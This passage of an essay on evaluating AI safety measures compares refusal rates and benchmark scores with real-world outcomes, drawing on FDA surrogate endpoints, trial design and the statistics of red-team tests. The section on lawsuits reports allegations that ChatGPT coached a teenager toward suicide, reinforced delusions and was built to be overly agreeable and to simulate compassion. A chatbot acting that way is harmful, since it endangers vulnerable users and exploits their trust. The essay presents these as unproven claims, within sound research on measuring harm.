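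All of these figures measure text against someone's view of a good reply, as does the research behind VERA-MH, a public benchmark for how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* treats the benchmark as valid if its scores match the judgement of expert clinicians, whose agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Matching clinicians is a sensible requirement, and it would catch a scorer that rewarded cruel replies, but it doesn't show that replies with higher scores reduce harm. Cardiologists also agreed that suppressing extra heartbeats was good for patients, until CAST found that drugs used to do so increased deaths.

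### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son in planning and taking his own life (Associated Press, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that year that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also said that it had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because its classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

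On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. OpenAI responded that it has added protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

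No court has established these claims, and OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement while the facts of the earlier mental health cases emerge. The lawsuits are still useful for deciding what to measure, because they concern deaths, injuries, delusions and dependence on a chatbot, none of which a refusal rate measures. The allegation about simulated compassion also complicates the case against refusing, because a chatbot that always continues the conversation and comforts the user might keep some people from seeking human help.

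Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide or prevent it. More than a million people a week may discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT, so some would die even if it had no effect on them or protected most of them. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, and families who never see the conversations may not know they have grounds to sue.

### Trials that measured outcomes

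Some trials of mental health chatbots have measured how people felt afterwards. The best known is a clinical trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. McBain told the Harvard Gazette that Therabot led to significant improvements on several measures, but added that there are few true clinical trials of such tools. He contrasted it with a chatbot marketed to schools. The study supporting that chatbot had data from 40 or 50 of 3,000 students and no comparison group, and it found a very modest improvement in distress after one month and none after three.

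Therabot's trial results are encouraging, but they don't validate refusals in a general chatbot. The trial tested a complete treatment, so it can't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from what the chatbot declined to discuss. People who join a trial of a therapy tool also know that they are getting mental health support, while a ChatGPT user may mention suicide when asking for help with homework. An improvement in average symptoms also doesn't show what happens in a suicidal crisis. McBain thought that a tool like Therabot could help people with depression or anxiety, but he wasn't comfortable with chatbots handling emergencies.

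This is the same difficulty as applying results from one class of drug to another. Stamatis and colleagues' audit of Ash doesn't solve it, because they studied safety behaviour rather than clinical benefit. They call for studies of how safety measures affect engagement and help-seeking. No public trial appears to have randomly assigned people to different ways of refusing or referring and recorded their outcomes.

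### A trial that clinicians could accept

It would be unethical to randomly assign suicidal users to receive dangerous information or to have their conversations cut off. But clinicians don't know how a chatbot should respond when a user declines a referral, and companies already handle this in very different ways. A trial could compare a few responses that an independent panel of clinicians and people who have been suicidal considers acceptable.

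Every participant would get crisis information when they first disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot would refuse every request for dangerous details. If the participant declined outside help, the chatbot would follow one of two randomly assigned styles:

- **Stay and return.** It accepts the answer, keeps talking, asks about safety and suggests outside help again later.
- **Explore obstacles.** It asks what makes seeking help difficult and suggests an option that fits the answer, such as texting instead of calling.

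Someone in a crisis can't give proper consent to an experiment, so researchers would need to ask adults for consent in advance, while they are well. Anyone who appeared to be in immediate danger would leave the assigned response style and get the strongest available response, including contact with a person where possible. The researchers would still count them in their assigned group. Before the trial began, an independent safety board would set a threshold for stopping it. Unlike CAST's board at its first review, this board would know which group was which.

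The main outcomes would be whether participants contacted a clinician, crisis service or trusted person within a week, and how distressed they were after a day, a week and a month. The researchers would have to follow participants who switched to another chatbot, since the assigned style may have failed them. The researchers should also decide beforehand what to conclude if the outcomes conflict, for example if one style leads more people to seek help but also increases distress.

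If 20% of one group and 25% of the other sought help, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half answered the follow-up questions, it would need to enrol about 2,200 in each. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, 100,000 people who had consented in advance would include about 150 such people a week. Recruiting 4,400 would take at least seven months, and longer in practice, because many would be the same people each week and some would accept the first referral. Recruiting people with a history of suicidal thoughts would be quicker.

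The researchers could also score every conversation for refusals, referrals and the five features that Judd and colleagues used, then check whether differences in any score predicted differences in the outcomes. Repeating the trial with other models and styles would begin to supply the missing data needed to estimate a trial-level association.

A trial of this size would be too small to show an effect on deaths, and help-seeking is only a surrogate for them. Its results might not apply to teenagers, who are central to several of the lawsuits. Since the chatbot would withhold dangerous information from everyone, the trial also could not measure how much those refusals protect people.

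## Deciding what to accept and monitoring harm after release

Somebody has to decide whether a safeguard is good enough to use, and what its developer may claim about it, before a trial of outcomes can finish. Drug regulators face similar decisions and sometimes accept an unproven surrogate provisionally, on condition that the company later measures the outcome.

### Approval before proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when strict trial requirements were delaying access to new drugs. The U.S. Code's section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* now lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency has to consider how severe and rare the disease is, and whether other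 treatments exist. The supporting evidence can come from epidemiology or from knowledge of how the disease works, so approval doesn't require a demonstrated trial-level association.

In return, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial, which measures the outcome itself. It must set the conditions for that trial by the day it approves the drug, and these may include a protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. It can withdraw approval by a faster procedure than usual on any of four grounds:

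- The company does not pursue the confirmatory trial diligently.
- The trial fails to verify the benefit.
- Other evidence shows that the drug has not proved safe or effective.
- The company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

Congress strengthened these rules in 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that three of the FDA's advisers resigned when the agency gave Aduhelm accelerated approval.

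The FDA also accepts a surrogate only for a stated use. Its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the disease, patients and type of drug for each surrogate. Blood pressure can support full approval of any type of drug for high blood pressure. A reduction in amyloid plaques can support only accelerated approval, for one type of Alzheimer's drug in people with early disease. For some osteoporosis drugs, bone density is enough to show a benefit in men, but only after the drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. If confirmatory trials fail, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table.

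However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that the table omits the evidence for each surrogate, so doctors and patients can't judge how much to trust each one.

### How often confirmation arrives

Confirmation is often late, and sometimes it relies on another surrogate. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) describes a study of 46 approved uses of cancer drugs, each of which had at least five years for a confirmatory trial. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% were off the market, and the remaining 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

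At least a fifth of these uses therefore gained regular approval without a demonstrated improvement in survival or quality of life. Of the 48 conversions in the study, 44% were based on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, which is itself a surrogate. Cliff, who led the research, noted that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an approval.

Late trials are common outside cancer too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 government report that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found eight drug uses for which a confirmatory trial had failed to show a benefit. Only one lost its approval as a result, more than 11 years after the FDA granted it. Three of the others, however, gained regular approval because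 different trials did show a benefit.

An overdue trial result should lower confidence in a drug, even before anyone sees the data. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest.

The time to withdrawal for cancer drugs that lacked a benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period 2013 to 2017, which is a sign of improvement. Even so, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that the 23 withdrawn cancer uses that had relied on trials without a comparison group lasted five years on average before withdrawal.

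### What waiting would have cost

Defenders of accelerated approval reply that patients also die while regulators wait. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson et al., 2024) cites an FDA estimate that the program brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years sooner. It also cites a model in which earlier access gave about 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life (range 148,000 to 368,000). Patterson and colleagues work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed group, and *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* discloses that the drug company Johnson & Johnson funded the model.

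Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, also found a large but very uneven benefit. They estimated that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, gained a total of 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average. Three of the 90 approved uses accounted for 68% of that gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

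As with drugs, delaying a filter that works leaves people exposed to harm, and delaying a new model withholds whatever good it would have done. Provisional acceptance is easier to justify for a filter than for a drug, because a company can switch off a bad filter within hours but a patient can't undo months of treatment. This holds only if somebody is measuring the outcome and would notice if the filter did harm.

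### Disclosing that a result is a surrogate

SPIRIT-Surrogate, for trial plans, and CONSORT-Surrogate, for published results, are 2024 reporting rules for trials whose main measure is a surrogate. Researchers who follow them should disclose weaknesses in the evidence but need not change the trial.

CONSORT-Surrogate requires the abstract of a trial report to identify the surrogate and the outcome it replaces. The report must give evidence that the surrogate is valid for the treatment, disease and population studied, or acknowledge that there is none. It must also discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harm, and describe any plans to measure the real outcome. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of trials from 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of 109 reports that relied on a surrogate discussed its validity.

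One of their examples is a procedure that treats high blood pressure by acting on the nerves to the kidneys. Blood pressure is an excellent surrogate for judging drugs, supported by 123 trials with 613,815 participants. A good report on the procedure would cite this evidence and add that it comes from drug trials, so it may not hold for the procedure.

An AI company could follow the same rules in a system card by writing, for example, "We measured refusals instead of overdoses. No study has tested whether this type of filter reduces overdoses."

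### Grading a claim about a safeguard

A developer, auditor or regulator could adapt these practices by limiting each claim to the kind of evidence behind it:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Output on tests | The model refuses more of these test requests | Users receive fewer harmful answers |
| Output in use | Users receive fewer harmful answers | Fewer people come to harm |
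| Effect on people | Fewer of these people come to this harm | The same is true of other people, harms or safeguards |

Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, falls between the first two rows until the company checks its forecasts after release.

If a company wants to suggest more than its evidence supports, it could make a provisional claim with a deadline. Here is an entry for the imaginary chatbot company whose users ask about illegal drugs:

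| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Provisional claim | The new filter is expected to reduce overdoses |
| Evidence so far | Output in use: harmful answers about doses fell from 40 to 10 per 100,000 replies |
| People and harm | Adults who use the company's own app in two named countries; overdoses that need hospital treatment |
| Not covered | Teenagers, other companies' apps, and questions about making drugs |
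| Confirmation | A randomised rollout that counts overdoses within 90 days, with results by December 31, 2027 |
| Result that confirms it | An estimated fall of at least 10%, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes no change |
| Result that withdraws it | An interval that excludes a fall of 10% or more, or a rise in overdoses past the safety board's threshold |
| No clear result by the deadline | The claim lapses |

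The automatic lapse is based on the FDA's experience. If an overdue claim stays in force until somebody acts against it, the company has little reason to confirm it quickly. Confirmation should use the outcome named in the entry, because a second surrogate would leave the original question unanswered.

If the company withdrew the claim, it would not always have to remove the filter. A cheap filter with no proven benefit may be worth keeping, but the company should remove one that increases overdoses. It could still report the fall in harmful answers, which the trial would not have contradicted.

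The developer would write the entry before release, and an outside auditor would check it and track the deadline, which a regulator with the necessary powers could enforce. Auditors should also keep records of their dealings with the developer. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found problems with 3 of the 24 drugs it reviewed, and records of some meetings with a manufacturer appeared to be missing.

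A model may be obsolete before its trial ends. Under an approach like the osteoporosis rule, once a filter has reduced overdoses with one model, the company could measure only harmful answers to support using the filter on the next model, as long as the filter and its users stay much the same. A different type of safeguard would need its own outcome trial.

Claims about reducing the gravest dangers cannot be confirmed against real-world harm. The FDA's table lists anthrax vaccines under a separate "Animal Rule", which allows approval without a human trial of protection because such a trial would be unethical. Similarly, a claim about biological weapons could rest on trials that measure uplift on harmless tasks. It should carry a permanent label saying so, rather than a deadline for confirmation.

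### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in a test of n independent prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit for p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts, it gives an upper limit of about 0.6%, or one harmful answer in about 170. Kaur's July 2026 paper on red-team evaluations shows how easily a test of this size can miss rarer failures:

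| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur's argument still leaves a use for benchmarks. If a model passes all 520 prompts, that is strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. A company could fairly use a modest test to make a strong claim about common failures, but only a weak one about rare failures.

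The limit of 3/n assumes that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, a test of 520 prompts is equivalent to only about 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%.

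Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one unsuccessful campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 prompts with no failures, if the prompts have to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. But the company has to measure both success rates by trying the attack on models known to be unsafe and models known to be safe. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports such a check.

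AI developers also report harm rates poorly. Kaur reviewed nine of their public documents and found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Without the number of trials, readers can't even apply the rule of three.

All these limits apply to output on tests. The rate in use could be higher than 3/n if real requests differ from the test prompts, and the formula does not measure injuries.

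### How many users a trial would need

The same arithmetic applies to people. If a company followed 3 million users and could be sure that none came to harm, the upper limit would be about one harm per million users. To find out whether a safeguard reduces a harm that does occur, the company needs two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users in each group is approximately:

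$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. If the safeguard cuts harm from 10 to 5 per million users, n is about 4.7 million, and the expected number of harms is about 47 in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it. Detecting a halving of any rare harm requires about the same 47 expected cases without the safeguard, so rarer harms require more users.

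Smaller effects and imperfect records make the trial much larger:

| Situation | Recorded harms per million, without and with the safeguard | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records of the relevant harms | 10 and 5 | 4.7 million |
| Records miss half of the harms | 5 and 2.5 | 9.4 million |
| Records include 10 unrelated harms per million | 20 and 15 | 11 million |
| Complete records, but harm falls by only 10% | 10 and 9 | 149 million |

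Only the largest companies could run even the first of these trials alone, because it would need about as many users as 1% of ChatGPT's weekly total. Smaller companies could test the same filter together and pool their results.

Only the company can assign users to a safeguard, but hospitals, insurers and governments hold most of the outcome records. A health authority could match the company's assignment records to the outcome records and give the researchers only the totals for each group. This would be easiest in countries with national health registers. An independent safety board would see the results as they came in and could stop the trial.

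### Ethical limits on randomising safeguards

A company shouldn't remove a safeguard known to protect people just to measure how well it works. It can reasonably run a randomised trial when experts disagree about whether a safeguard helps, or when it is choosing between two versions that experts consider acceptable.

Consent is harder to arrange. Users can agree to take part and to have their health records linked, though those who agree may differ from those who don't. Children need extra protection. Someone who receives a fraudulent letter has no chance to consent to the sender being assigned to the group without a filter. A trial that could expose outsiders to serious injury should therefore compare only safeguards that already meet a minimum standard. No trial would be acceptable if it left a group without safeguards against weapons that could kill thousands of people.

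However, avoiding a trial isn't automatically more ethical. A company that gives a new filter to everyone also exposes people to its unknown effects, and without a comparison group it may never learn what they are.

### Where records of harm come from

Most harms will come to light outside a trial. Each source of records has gaps that affect what it can show:

| Source | Missing denominator | Reporting bias | Attribution problem |
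|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised rollouts | People whom users could harm | A safeguard that urges people to seek help may lead to more recorded cases | The effect on a group is clear, but not which cases the safeguard caused or prevented |
| Incident databases | Users and conversations without an incident | Dramatic cases and famous companies attract more reports | Reports may not show what would have happened without AI |
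| Hospital records | Patients who used a chatbot | People who never seek care are absent | Staff may not ask about chatbots |
| Police records | Offenders who used a model | Victims may not report fraud or abuse | Investigators may never see the conversation |
| Crisis-line records | Users who saw the number | Only people who make contact appear | More calls could mean more distress or more willingness to get help |
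| Surveys | People who died or could not be reached | Embarrassment, poor memory and dropout | People may misjudge what caused their distress |
| Lawsuits | Similar conversations that led to no lawsuit | Families need evidence, money and a lawyer | Each side argues for a different cause, and a settlement may leave it unresolved |

To tell whether a product has become safer, evaluators need the number of users and some estimate of under-reporting, as well as the number of harm reports. If the number of users doubles, reports can rise by half even though the rate per user has fallen by a quarter. If news coverage also made people twice as likely to report a harm, the true rate of harm per user has fallen by more than 60%.

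Lawsuits and incident databases are still useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. Conversations disclosed in a lawsuit may also show how the harm developed. Hospital and police records are better for counting harms, because they existed before chatbots and can supply a baseline. Measuring a safeguard's effect would ideally take a randomised rollout linked to these records.

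*Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), similarly recommends measuring conditions before release, as a baseline, and again afterwards. It argues that purely technical tests can't measure how much harm an AI system adds to what happened before, or attribute that harm correctly. It also suggests an organisation, modelled on computer security emergency teams, that would collect reports of AI failures and work with developers to fix them.

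### What companies have to disclose

Drug companies must report on their confirmatory trials even before they have results. The U.S. Code's section *Reports of postmarketing studies* requires them to describe progress towards enrolment targets and milestones, and since the 2022 reforms they have had to report every 180 days.

The best-known AI laws concentrate on individual incidents. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also requires incident reports, but its definition focuses on catastrophes and loss of control, so one user's overdose after bad advice would not normally count. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued.

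As enacted, none of these three laws requires a company to compare outcomes for users with and without a safeguard. Incident reports and referral counts could contribute to such a comparison, but the company would also have to disclose how many people used the product and what happened to them.

Outside assessments have so far focused on models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to check claims about capabilities and safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model, a version without some of its safeguards, its raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received includes no records of what happened to users. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication.

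In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let some outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors could check claims about outcomes as well as models, if their agreements gave them access to the necessary data. They would need to see how the company assigned users to safeguards, the totals for each group, and any complaints or legal claims. They would also need the right to publicly report a missed deadline or a failed trial without the company's approval.
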